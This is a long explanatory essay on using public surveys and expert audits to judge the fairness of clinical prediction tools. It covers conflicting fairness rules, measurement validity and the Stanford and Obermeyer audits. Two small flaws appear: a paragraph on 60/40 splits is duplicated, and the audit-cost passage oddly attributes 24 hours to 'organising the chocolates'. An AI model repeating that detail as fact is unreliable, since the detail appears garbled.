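# Public Surveys as Evidence on the Fairness of Clinical Prediction Tools

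## Clinical prediction tools, fairness rules and lay judgement

A clinical prediction tool is a formula or model that estimates a patient's risk, outcome or priority to inform a medical decision. Doctors use these tools to judge who would benefit from a preventive drug or a biopsy, and health systems use them to ration scarce resources such as donor organs. A tool may serve one group of patients worse than another, and specialists disagree about what serving them equally would mean. Some researchers have therefore asked members of the public, in surveys and in longer discussions. How much we can learn from the answers depends on what the tools do and on what "fair" can mean when applied to a formula.

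Clinical prediction tools can be simple. In *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025) count a fixed starting age for mammograms as an algorithm, alongside risk scores and AI models that read retinal scans, because any of them may disadvantage some patients.

The pooled cohort equation is a typical tool for estimating risk. Medical guidelines have directed physicians to use it since 2013, according to an internist's article in Undark, *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026). The equation's developers used data from long-running heart studies that enrolled patients between 1968 and 1990. The doctor enters the patient's age, blood pressure, cholesterol and a few other facts, including race (the newer PREVENT equations leave race out). The equation gives the probability of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten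 years. Doctor and patient use this probability to help decide whether the patient should take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Two patients with the same risk may decide differently because they feel differently about taking a daily pill.

An allocation score, by contrast, ranks patients for a scarce treatment. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when hospitals feared running out of ventilators, Kent, Paulus and colleagues (2020) considered how prediction models could help direct ventilators to the patients most likely to benefit, in *When predictions are used to allocate scarce health care resources*. They pointed out that the order of the patients matters more here than the accuracy of each number. If a model overstates the chance of survival of all five patients by ten percentage points, three ventilators still go to the same three people. The same error in a heart-risk estimate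 could put many patients on a drug they do not need.

### Scarce organs and statins

Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, sort medical decisions by what the patient would like the prediction to be. They call a decision non-polar when doctor and patient both want an accurate prediction and the right treatment differs between patients. Deciding whether to take a statin is one example. If the risk estimate is too low, the patient misses a drug that would have helped, and if it is too high, they risk side effects for little benefit.

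Everyone on a transplant list wants to rank high, because there are fewer organs than people who could use one. Paulus and Kent call a decision polar when everyone wants the same result. A decision is also polar if everyone would prefer a low score, as when an agency screens families for child abuse or a hospital selects people for involuntary commitment.

They argue that fairness between groups is most at issue in the polar cases, because questions of justice arise where people make conflicting claims. Patients compete for a kidney, but giving one person a statin doesn't stop another from getting one. In their view, a tool used for the statin decision only needs to predict well for every group. They even argue that leaving race out can make predictions worse for everybody when race adds information that isn't in the other variables, and worst for minorities, whose estimates then move towards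 the majority's. For organs, a tool can predict equally well for all groups and still lead to an allocation that people have reason to call unfair.

*Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* (Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, 2024) supports the distinction. It reports that a 14-person expert panel agreed on 31 items, one of which is that polar and non-polar predictions raise different ethical considerations. Its example of the non-polar kind is a prostate biopsy after a raised blood test. Paulus and Kent both co-wrote the guidance, so the panel's agreement is not an independent check on their idea.

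The line between polar and non-polar decisions is also not always easy to draw. Doctors use the same estimate of kidney function to set drug doses, where the patient wants an accurate estimate, and to place people on transplant lists, where the patient wants priority. Paulus and Kent mention this case and concede that the polarity of a prediction may not be obvious. They reserve "fairness" for polar decisions and call unequal accuracy "bias", but a patient whose heart-risk formula works badly for people like them would presumably call that unfair too. If a survey uses the word "fairness" without explaining it, respondents could have either meaning in mind.

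### Three fairness rules

A fairness rule is a stated condition that a tool must meet to count as fair. Researchers have proposed dozens, most of them related to the three below. S is the tool's score, Y is the actual outcome (1 if the patient has it, 0 if not) and G is the patient's group. P(Y = 1 | G = a) is the probability of the outcome among members of group a. This is the group's base rate, the share of its members who have the outcome.

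**Independence** requires the scores to have the same distribution in every group. For every threshold t,

P(S > t | G = a) = P(S > t | G = b).

If the tool only flags people as high risk, this rule requires it to flag the same fraction of each group, however many in each group are ill. The rule is also called demographic parity or statistical parity. *Towards Fair Predictions*, a 2026 paper on survival models, says someone might want the rule in health care because it divides the resource equally among the groups. Paulus and Kent think a breach of this rule is probably the most common notion of unfairness, and the least rigorous.

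**Separation** applies the same requirement to people whose actual outcome is the same. For y = 0 and for y = 1,

P(S > t | Y = y, G = a) = P(S > t | Y = y, G = b).

For a tool that flags people, this means equal error rates. Healthy people get false alarms equally often in both groups, and the tool misses sick people equally often in both.

**Sufficiency** starts from the score instead. For every score s,

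P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b).

One fairness rule requires that a given score carry the same chance of the outcome in every group. Calibration within groups is slightly stricter, because the score must also match the actual risk. For example, of every 100 people in either group with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 go on to have the outcome.

The last two rules differ partly in standpoint. Sufficiency concerns what a score means, which is what a doctor who has a patient's test result wants to know. A healthy person who had a needless biopsy already knows the outcome and asks how likely the mistake was, which is a question about separation. Both seem reasonable to want, and it is not obvious at first why a well-made tool should not provide both.

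### Why the rules conflict

In a hypothetical example, two groups have 1,000 people each. In group A, 300 people have the disease, and in group B, 100 do. In both groups, a tool finds 80% of the cases, and half of the people it flags have the disease.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 300 | 100 |
| Cases the tool flags | 240 | 80 |
| Healthy people the tool flags | 240 | 80 |
| Share of flagged people who are cases | 50% | 50% |
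| False alarm rate among the healthy | 240/700 = 34% | 80/900 = 9% |
| Share of the whole group flagged | 48% | 16% |

The tool finds the same share of cases in both groups, and a flag is equally likely to be right in either. Yet a healthy member of group A is almost four times as likely as a healthy member of group B to get a false alarm. This difference is unintended and arises because group A has more cases. The tool therefore flags more people in group A, and because half of all flags are wrong, it also gives group A more false alarms, which are spread over fewer healthy people.

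Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation. Let p be the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flagged people who are true cases, FNR the share of cases the tool misses, and FPR the false alarm rate. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The false alarm rate is 0.3/0.7 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.34 for group A and 0.1/0.9 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.09 for group B. When PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, only the base rate can differ on the right-hand side, so groups with different base rates must have different false alarm rates.

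Suppose the tool's makers lower group A's false alarm rate to 9% while still finding 240 cases. The tool now flags about 62 healthy people in group A, so a flagged person there has a 79% chance of disease, against 50% in group B. The doctor can no longer interpret a flag the same way for both groups. If the makers instead aim for independence and flag 320 people in each group, at least 220 of group B's flags must be false alarms, because that group has only 100 cases.

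The original tool does not even fully satisfy sufficiency, because the rule also covers the people the tool leaves unflagged. Among them, 60 of 520 in group A have the disease (12%), compared with 20 of 840 in group B (2%). Paulus and Kent give an example in which flagged people have the same risk in both groups, and so do unflagged people. The groups have outcome rates of 20% and 30%. In the first group, the tool has a false alarm rate of 20%, and the risk is 50% for flagged people and about 6% for unflagged people. To keep those risks the same in the second group, the false alarm rate there has to rise to about 39%.

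This arithmetic became famous through a dispute about criminal justice. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that a high-risk label meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova showed that the first claim followed from the second, given recorded reoffending rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the dispute to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers found that rival definitions of a fair educational or employment test could not all be satisfied at once.

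In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a method of assigning risk scores can meet three conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups among people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups among people who do not. The proof does not depend on the source of the scores, so it covers a doctor's unaided estimates as much as a computer's, and abandoning the tool does not remove the conflict.

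Smola and Smola set out what happens when base rates differ and someone asks for any two of the three rules:

- Independence and sufficiency cannot both hold at all. If scores had the same distribution in both groups and meant the same in both, the groups would have the same average outcome, and they do not.
- Independence and separation can both hold only for a useless tool. The gap between the shares of each group that a tool flags equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between its hit rate and its false alarm rate. To close the first gap, the tool must flag the sick and the healthy equally often.
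- Separation and sufficiency can both hold only for a perfect predictor.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that people have read too much into the theorem. They find that if one tolerates a small margin between groups, many models come close to equal false alarm rates, miss rates and predictive value at once, even when base rates differ moderately. This conflicts with the theorem less than it may seem, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that satisfying the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

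Chouldechova's formula shows that the gap in false alarm rates narrows as the groups' base rates get closer or the tool's flags become more accurate. In the example, base rates of 30% and 10% give false alarm rates of 34% and 9%, a gap too large for any tolerance that people would call small. If the base rates were 12% and 10%, the false alarm rates would be 11% and 9%, a difference few people would dispute. With the original base rates but a tool whose flags were right nine times in ten, they would be 4% and 1%.

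Adding more fairness rules does not solve the problem either. Smola and Smola prove that, whenever the two groups' data differ, a tool that passes any finite list of fairness criteria still fails some other criterion. Their standard is severe because it treats any remaining difference between the groups' data as unfairness. In practice, they advise choosing criteria to suit the setting and the people affected.

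That choice is a value judgement, and specialists make it differently. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) chooses a measure from the separation family for allocating health resources, but accepts that this measure guarantees neither independence nor sufficiency. Paulus and Kent want patients and their advocates to have a say, alongside clinicians and developers. When people cannot agree on a rule, Ladin and colleagues recommend relying on a fair procedure, with input from those affected, openness, and a way to appeal or revise the result.

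### Asking the public, and auditing the tool

A lay judgement is an assessment by people without professional training in medicine or statistics, including patients. Researchers collect these judgements in several ways. They may show respondents a tool's outputs, such as its predictions about offers of donor kidneys, and ask how fair these are. They may describe versions of a tool that satisfy different fairness rules, often in a vignette (a short hypothetical case), and ask which version respondents would choose. They may list facts a tool could use, such as age, race or income, and ask which are fair to use. In a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between described options, such as two patients who differ in age and time on the waiting list, and researchers estimate from these choices how much weight respondents give each feature. Researchers may also bring a group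 together to hear evidence, question experts and deliberate before giving a view.

All of these yield perceived fairness, meaning how fair people say a tool is. The general literature on it is sizeable but uneven. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 studies with more than 25,000 observations. Of these, 23 came from the United States alone, and the most common setting was criminal justice, with eleven studies. Most of the work examined the fairness of outcomes. Some examined the process, which certain computer scientists defined narrowly as the choice of inputs and social scientists defined more broadly, to include such things as whether a decision is consistent or open to revision. Two studies of "fairness" may therefore have measured different things. Views about bail or hiring also may not apply to a transplant list,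 where the person who loses out is another patient.

In an expert audit, specialists compare the tool's inputs and predictions with what happened to the patients, then compare the errors and effects across groups, without collecting opinions. For the tool in the example, an audit would produce the figures of 34% and 9%, which a survey respondent could not have guessed. It would not establish whether that gap is worse than a flag that means different things in different groups.

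Audits also have a weakness, because they depend on the recorded outcome being the right one. Ladin and colleagues warn that the usual performance measures do not detect when an outcome means different things in different groups. Detecting this requires knowing how the records were produced. For example, an American algorithm used future health costs as a proxy for medical need and gave Black patients the same scores as white patients who were less sick.

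## What a public judgement could be evidence of

Suppose researchers describe a kidney allocation score to members of the public and ask how fair it is. Someone could use the answers to support any of three claims:

- (a) The tool treats groups of patients differently in fact.
- (b) A given fairness rule is the right one for this use.
- (c) People accept the tool, or regard it as legitimate.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. The hypothetical tool that gave false alarms to 34% of healthy people in one group and 9% in the other treats the groups differently, whatever anyone thinks of it. Patients who have never seen those figures might still accept the tool. Their acceptance would not settle whether its makers ought to equalise the false alarm rates or keep a flag's meaning the same for everyone.

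### What each claim would need

An answer is good evidence for a claim if people would probably have answered differently had the claim been false. Survey answers rarely meet this test for claim (a), because respondents cannot guess how a tool's errors are distributed across groups. If the questionnaire includes the error rates, respondents can repeat them, but the researchers already had those figures.

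Patients sometimes know things that an auditor does not. Heinrichs (2023), in *Hammer or Measuring Tape?*, describes NarxCare, an American system for detecting misuse of prescription drugs, which doctors began to consult before prescribing pain medication. The system treats long journeys, cash payments and visits to several doctors as warning signs. A patient who lives hours from the nearest specialist knows that the journey has an innocent explanation, and an auditor could use that patient's complaint to decide where to look. It took a separate analysis to find that these criteria affected women, people of colour, rural patients and the underinsured significantly more than others.

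People also cannot detect unequal treatment by checking that a tool's criteria are reasonable. Heinrichs gives the example of an American kidney policy that aimed to gain the most quality-adjusted years of life from each organ. Ethnicity was not among its criteria, and a fair-minded person could have approved all of them. But transplants last longer when the tissue of donor and recipient match, and tissue types differ between populations. Because most donors were white, patients of colour received fewer transplants.

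A lay answer could support claim (b) in two ways, which need different evidence. First, lay people might be good judges of fairness, so that their preference for a rule is a sign that the rule is right. We would then want to know that they understood what each rule does and to whom, had thought about the objections, and would give the same answer next month or under a different wording. Second, the public might be entitled to choose the rule whether or not they choose well, as voters are entitled to choose a government. We would then want to know who took part and whether they knew they were making a decision. Nobody has authorised a few hundred volunteers on a website to decide for kidney patients, though they may be thoughtful judges.

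The obvious way to test claim (c) is to ask people. The sample should resemble the population in question, the description should resemble the tool patients will encounter, and the answers should be related to what people later do, such as registering as donors or appealing against decisions. Even then, a survey can only show that people regard a tool as legitimate. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities*, a case study of an initiative on waiting times, defines legitimacy as the moral authority of the people who decide. Patients may accept a decision made by someone without that authority because they don't know who made it or see no point in objecting.

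### The case for asking

A statistician can prove that a hospital must give up one fairness rule to satisfy another, but the proof doesn't establish which one to give up. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) make this point about the COMPAS dispute in *Measurement and Fairness*. They call it a disagreement about values, though it looked technical because each side had a formula. In their view, arguing about it in mathematical terms hides the choice from the people it is most likely to affect.

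In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong goes further and treats the choice between fairness rules as political. Drawing on the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Wong explains that rival rules serve the interests of different people, such as judges and defendants. Choosing a rule therefore favours some people over others, so Wong invokes the principle that people significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it, directly or through others. Wong also cites the view that it is normally wrong to impose a serious risk on people without their consent, but concedes in a footnote that philosophers dispute whether individual consent can work for decisions about whole populations.

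Wong thinks laws against discrimination are useful but do not fully settle the matter. They change slowly, and an algorithm can disadvantage people through patterns in the data that match no group the law protects.

Even if the public should have a say, researchers still have to decide how to use its answers. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) propose what they call a descriptive approach. Descriptive ethics is the study of the moral attitudes people hold, whereas normative ethics is the study of what people should do. Srivastava and colleagues asked online workers which of two imaginary algorithms was more discriminatory, and inferred from the choices which fairness rule each worker seemed to follow. They justify the method by arguing that the most appropriate rule in a given setting is the one that reflects people's idea of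 fairness there. That argument is normative because it concerns which rule a tool ought to meet, so no experiment on attitudes could establish it.

*How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2019) makes the weaker, more defensible claim that public attitudes are a useful input to a conversation between technologists and ethicists. On this view, a survey can inform a judgement about fairness without settling it.

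Respondents do not need to understand the formulas to contribute. According to *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019), people often cannot say what they mean by fairness but can recognise unfairness when they see it. The paper proposes asking them whether one particular person should get an outcome at least as good as another's. Their answers become constraints, and the algorithm then predicts as accurately as it can within them.

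The philosopher Norman Daniels came to the question of public involvement through health budgets. In *Accountability for reasonableness*, Daniels (2000) recounts that some countries set up national commissions to write principles for rationing care, but the principles proved too general to decide actual cases. Reasonable people disagree about how much priority the worst-off patients should have, and about whether benefits to different people can be added together. Daniels therefore proposes that they agree on a fair process and accept its results. In this process, decision makers must publish their reasons, and fair-minded people would have to accept those reasons as relevant to meeting health needs fairly. People must also be able to challenge a decision and get it revised. Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin add that someone must enforce these conditions.

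Wong applies the same conditions to fairness rules. A developer would have to publish the rule it chose and its reasons. Wong adds that the developer must explain in plain language which groups the tool affects and how. If the developer cannot do this, Wong considers the use of the tool illegitimate.

Srivastava and colleagues and Daniels both give the public a role, but they would use a survey differently. If 70% of respondents want a tool to flag the same share of every group, then on Srivastava and colleagues' descriptive approach that is a strong reason to adopt the rule. In Daniels's process, the other 30% can still ask for a justification, and it is not obvious that they should accept "most people preferred it" as one. The process needs people's reasons, which a rating alone does not supply. *What do District Health Planners in Tanzania think about improving priority setting* explains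 that the range of participants also matters, because some relevant reasons may never come up unless every kind of stakeholder takes part.

Heinrichs finds a gap in Daniels's account that also applies to surveys. The kidney policy could have passed the test of relevant reasons and still produced unequal access, because the participants would have judged the criteria without seeing their effects. Heinrichs wants someone to measure those effects first and bring the results to the discussion. A lay judgement on claim (b) would then depend on an expert answer to claim (a). The expert answer also depends on such judgements, since Heinrichs admits that specialists may have decided what was worth measuring without involving the groups concerned.

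### Approval does not make a rule right

Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, objects that the work Srivastava and colleagues present as descriptive rests on two moral assumptions: that people are good judges of fairness, and that they broadly share one view of it. Cooper tests both against affirmative action, the American policy of increasing the representation of historically marginalised groups in universities and workplaces. Its supporters see it as a remedy for unfairness, but some white Americans call it reverse discrimination. Cooper asks why some people's sense of fairness should guide the choice of a rule if that sense is itself unfair.

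The usual reply is that specialists also disagree about the rules, and that their training does not protect them from prejudice. Cooper's objection refutes the claim that public approval makes a rule right, but not the more modest view of Saxena and colleagues that approval is one consideration among several.

Defenders of public involvement can also limit what the public may choose. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, hold that wider considerations of justice, such as a ban on discrimination, constrain any decision, however fair the process. Such a ban would stop a majority from voting to put a minority at the bottom of a transplant list. It helps less in choosing between separation and sufficiency, because each side in the COMPAS dispute thought its own rule was the proper test of discrimination.

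The assumption that people share a view of fairness causes more trouble for the descriptive approach. If respondents split 60 to 40, there is no single "people's idea of fairness" for a tool to reflect, and choosing the majority's view requires a defence of majority rule that a survey cannot provide. Cooper suggests giving more weight to the community that the tool affects most.

If respondents split 60 to 40, they share no single idea of fairness for a tool to reflect. Choosing the majority's view requires a justification for majority rule, which a survey cannot provide. Cooper suggests giving more weight to the community that the tool affects most.

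### Whether the survey measures fairness

Fairness is what Jacobs and Wallach call a construct, something nobody can observe directly. To measure it, researchers have to choose something observable to stand in for it, and the two may not match. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of a company that uses past salary to measure the quality of its employees. The company would record existing pay gaps between men and women as differences in quality.

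Jacobs and Wallach wrote about computer systems, but their tests work equally well for a questionnaire. Reliability means that repeated measurements agree as long as what is being measured has not changed. They cite a statistical model that scored an experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, which suggests the model was unreliable. Validity means, roughly, that a measurement captures what it claims to. They divide validity into seven aspects, which here apply to the question "How fair is this tool, from 1 to 7?"

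| Aspect of validity | What it would require of the ratings |
|---|---|
| Face | They look plausible |
| Content | The question covers what fairness means here, and the researchers state which meaning they intend |
| Convergent | They roughly agree with other sound measures of perceived fairness |
| Discriminant | They do not mainly follow something else, such as trust in hospitals |
| Predictive | They help to predict related facts, such as who appeals against a decision |
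| Hypothesis | They bear out well-founded expectations, for instance about how people react to news of unequal errors |
| Consequential | Using them has effects that people would want |

Fairness ratings may lack discriminant validity. A respondent who likes their own doctor may give the tool a 6, and one who dislikes computers may give it a 2, without either having thought about groups of patients. Content validity is harder to establish, because respondents who mean different things by "fair" all contribute to the same average.

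Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and ask researchers to say which understanding of fairness they are measuring. They do not conclude that contested concepts are unmeasurable. A survey could ask whether false alarms should be equally common in every group, without using the word "fair", but respondents could then express only the ideas that the researchers thought of. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed at least one of the rules they tested represents human judgement well.

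More concrete questions have another problem, because people can approve of the same outcome for different reasons. Saxena and colleagues asked people to judge ways of dividing a loan between two applicants, and point out that they were testing the outcomes that definitions of fairness allow, not the definitions themselves. An equal split is compatible both with treating similar people similarly and with never favouring a worse applicant over a better one, so someone who approves of it may hold either principle, or neither.

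Experts' measures face the same criticism. Jacobs and Wallach argue that formulas comparing rates between groups leave out much of what philosophers and lawyers mean by fairness, including justice for past wrongs. An audit can show that error rates are equal, but calling that result "fairness" requires a further argument, as it does for a survey.

### Consultation without power

A hospital could run a well-designed survey, ignore the answers and still announce that it had consulted the public. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) call this kind of practice "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They draw on examples from other fields, including international development, where agencies used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes. They also note that some cities require developers to hold public workshops before they get a permit,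 and that these workshops can become a performance in which the experts disregard what people tell them.

Most surveys would count as what Sloane and colleagues call participation as consultation, a short project in which designers ask people for their views and then leave. They contrast it with long-term partnerships in which the people affected share in the design. They also want organisations to recognise participation as work, ask for consent and offer payment. Saxena and colleagues paid their participants 20 cents each, and Srivastava and colleagues paid 5 dollars. Neither group was deciding about a real tool, so they had no decision-making power to share with participants. But a developer who cited their results in support of a real tool would be using the participants' approval for something the participants never considered.

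This objection concerns what an organisation does with the answers, and careful answers remain informative even if a hospital ignores them. The objection is stronger against claim (c). If people accept a tool because they believe the public influenced it, and the public did not, their acceptance is based on a false belief.

Where only a short consultation is feasible, Sloane and colleagues ask designers to fit it to the setting, make sure they are hearing from the right people, and document what they did. Daniels's conditions would also help, because an organisation that must publish its reasons and hear appeals cannot so easily ignore what people told it. The number of lay members may matter too. Daniels mentions a study of two committees that decided on new medical technologies, in which the single lay member of the cardiac committee was less effective than the three lay members of the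 cancer committee.

### Averages and the people affected

Suppose 100 people rate a tool from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). The tool makes no difference to 90 of them, and they give it an average of 6.5. The other 10 belong to a group that it serves badly, and they give it an average of 1.5. The overall mean is

(90 × 6.5 + 10 × 1.5) / 100 = (585 + 15) / 100 = 6.0.

Reporting that the public rated the tool 6.0 out of 7 would be accurate, but readers would probably take it to mean that nearly everyone was content. A larger sample in the same proportions, say 10,000 respondents, would still have a mean of 6.0, and the smaller margin of error would make that figure look more trustworthy. If the affected group made up 1% of the sample, the mean would rise to 6.45, even though the tool treated each person in that group just as badly.

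Comparing means can also lead to choosing the wrong version of a tool. Suppose the developers change the tool so that the affected group's average rises from 1.5 to 5.5, while everyone else's falls from 6.5 to 6.0. The overall mean falls from 6.0 to (540 + 55) / 100 = 5.95. Anyone who compares the two versions by their means will keep the old one, even though the change raises the minority's average by four points and lowers the majority's by only half a point.

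Wong adopts a test that would reverse this choice. The test comes from the philosopher Gabriele Badano, whose *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism* criticises Daniels's account of fair process. As Wong interprets it, decision makers should choose the option that is most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable. In the example, those people rate the old version at 1.5 and the new one at 5.5.

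Researchers can avoid much of the problem by reporting each group separately and recruiting enough members of the small ones. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, so a survey may need to include far more affected patients than a proportional sample would. Researchers also have to identify the right groups. Srivastava and colleagues compared their respondents by gender, race, age, education and politics, but Cooper observes that they did not focus on the people a given use of algorithms would affect differently. A Black respondent with healthy kidneys and a white respondent on dialysis have different stakes in an allocation score, and a breakdown by race alone would miss this.

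Separate figures still need interpretation. On a transplant list, a rating of 1.5 could come from people whom the tool wrongs or from people who have lost an advantage they should never have had. Both groups are affected and would be angry. Wong proposes publishing who gains and who loses from each rule, so that participants can recognise a self-serving argument. To tell the two groups apart, researchers would have to ask respondents for their reasons and check those reasons against an audit of what the tool does.

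## What expert audits measure and find

Expert auditors make several choices before they calculate anything, and a different choice can reverse the result. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit at Stanford's hospitals in unusual detail, including the hours each step took.

### Choosing the decision and the outcome

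The auditor first settles which decision the tool informs. At Stanford, the decision was whether to talk with a seriously ill patient about the care they want near the end of life, which doctors call advance care planning. Two models, neither of which uses race, estimated each patient's risk of dying within a year and flagged everyone above a threshold. The End-of-Life Index, from the health-records company Epic, uses 46 facts about a patient. Stanford's own model uses 13,189, including the tests and procedures that doctors ordered over the past year, and covers only people in hospital.

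The team tested Epic's model at a threshold of 15% in primary care and 45% in hospital, and Stanford's at 25%. A lower threshold means fewer missed patients and more false alarms, so a model's error rates apply only to the threshold at which they were measured.

Next, the auditor needs to know what happened to the patients. Waiting to see who died would have taken a year or more, so Lu and colleagues used a proxy, asking doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within a year (two years in primary care). If the doctor would not be surprised, the patient counted as someone the model should have flagged.

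Doctors' answers to this question are a rough substitute for data on deaths. Lu and colleagues cite a review of 16 studies in which the answers identified between 12% and 93% of the patients who died within a year. Their audit therefore measured how far the models agreed with doctors. One of the two cancer doctors who supplied answers occasionally looked at the Stanford model's flag first, which would make that model look better.

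For primary care, the team calculated in advance that it needed 176 answers, and 70 of the 79 clinicians it asked supplied 338 usable ones. The target was for all patients together, so it did not guarantee enough patients in any one group.

| Setting and model | Cases | Flagged | Share of the doctors' at-risk patients flagged | Share of flags the doctors agreed with | Observed ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
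| Primary care, Epic | 338 | 30 | 25/68 = 37% | 25/30 = 83% | 4.1 |
| Inpatient cancer care, Epic | 150 | 32 | 28/105 = 27% | 28/32 = 88% | 3.0 |
| Inpatient cancer care, Stanford | 114 | 85 | 70/79 = 89% | 70/85 = 82% | 1.7 |
| Hospital medicine, Epic | 305 | 34 | 26/133 = 20% | 26/34 = 76% | 2.5 |
| Hospital medicine, Stanford | 225 | 85 | 68/99 = 69% | 68/85 = 80% | 1.5 |

The last column, a check on calibration, is the number of patients the doctors considered at risk divided by the number the model predicted, so 1 would be perfect agreement. In primary care the doctors named 68 patients, while the model's probabilities added up to 16.4. The doctors were thinking about two years and the model predicted one, and a doctor may be unsurprised by a death that they still think unlikely, so this gap does not show that the model underestimated deaths.

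Several of the clinicians thought the most important figure was the share of flags that were correct, and both models did well on it. A patient that a model missed would probably care more about the share of at-risk patients it found, which was much lower for Epic's model.

### Comparing groups

The auditor then repeats these calculations for each group of patients. The Stanford team grouped patients by sex, age, recorded race and ethnicity, and combinations of sex with race and ethnicity. Hospital records of race are often wrong. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work at a Stanford clinic that found the records frequently disagreed with what patients reported.

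Broad categories can also hide errors. Chakradeo and colleagues discuss Danish growth charts for unborn babies, which use Scandinavian babies as the standard. Doctors using them may wrongly classify babies of Southeast Asian descent as too small and babies of Chinese descent as too large. If an auditor put both groups into a single "Asian" category, the two errors could cancel out.

At Stanford, neither model performed differently for men and women overall. The most striking result came from Epic's model in cancer care. Among Hispanic patients whose recorded race was "Other", it flagged 2 of the 22 whom doctors considered at risk, or 9%, compared with 27% for all patients. It flagged 2 of the 9 women in this group and none of the 13 men, a result that comparisons by sex alone or ethnicity alone would not have revealed.

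With only 13 cases, the auditor has to report how uncertain the result is. Lu and colleagues used a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing data and recalculates the figure each time. But if all 13 cases are misses, every new sample also gives zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the result were certain. The team acknowledges this flaw and recommends an exact method for small groups. Under that method, detecting none of 13 cases is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 25%.

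If the model's 28 correct flags had fallen at random among the 105 at-risk patients, they would have missed all 13 men about once in 76 tries. That is unlikely, but the team examined dozens of groups, and a few such results will turn up by chance among that many. Some patients also appear in the data more than once because they returned to hospital. The finding is a good reason to check the model on many more Hispanic patients before relying on it.

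It is also unclear whether the model underestimated these patients' risk or the doctors overestimated it. Lu and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because the doctors considered similar shares of this group (73%) and of all cancer patients (70%) to be at risk. In hospital medicine, however, doctors considered only 18% of the same Hispanic group to be at risk, compared with 44% of all patients. Those patients may have been healthier, or the doctors may have judged them differently, and an audit that treats doctors' answers as the truth cannot distinguish between these explanations.

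The last step is to trace how the tool affects people's care. A patient the tool misses loses nothing if their doctor starts the conversation anyway, and a flag doesn't help if everyone ignores it. The Stanford audit did not take this step. Lu and colleagues warn that a favourable audit does not guarantee fair treatment or smaller differences in health.

### The cost of an audit, and its readers

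The audit took an average of 115 hours of work per setting, spread over eight to ten months. Processing and analysing the data took 48 hours, asking doctors for their answers took 24, and organising the chocolates took another 24. The doctors needed only about seven hours in total to answer. The team thinks it could repeat the audit in 75 hours. That is feasible for a large hospital, though Stanford already had researchers who could do the work and staff with access to the records.

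The team presented the results to the people who would decide whether to use the models, and ten of them completed a survey. Seven were senior physicians, one was a physician assistant and two led the advance care planning programme. All ten said that results for separate groups would affect their decision, and nine said the same of calibration within groups. Many of the decision makers had also co-written the paper, so their support for audits is unsurprising.

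When asked what it means for a model to be fair, six people described similar performance across groups of patients. Two said fairness depends on how people use the model, since finding more patients in one group could help or harm them. One person mentioned income and insurance, and one asked whether the data were representative.

Even these answers don't make clear which fairness rule respondents wanted. One respondent wanted a model that does not "over or under flag" patients by race, ethnicity, age or sex. This could mean flagging the same share of every group, which is independence, or the same share of at-risk people in each group, which is part of separation.

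### When the outcome is wrong

An unfair tool can pass later tests if the outcome it predicts was badly chosen. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the American algorithm that used future health costs as a proxy for medical need. Health systems used its scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the quantity it predicted, which outsiders rarely get for a commercial tool. Their data covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients.

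The algorithm came close to sufficiency when judged by cost. Black patients with a median score went on to cost $5,147 a year, and white patients with the same score $4,995. But it failed when judged by health, because at the 97th percentile of scores, above which the programme automatically selected patients, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients.

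The algorithm predicted costs accurately but underestimated Black patients' illness, because Black patients generated on average $1,801 less in costs each year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this difference, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

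The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

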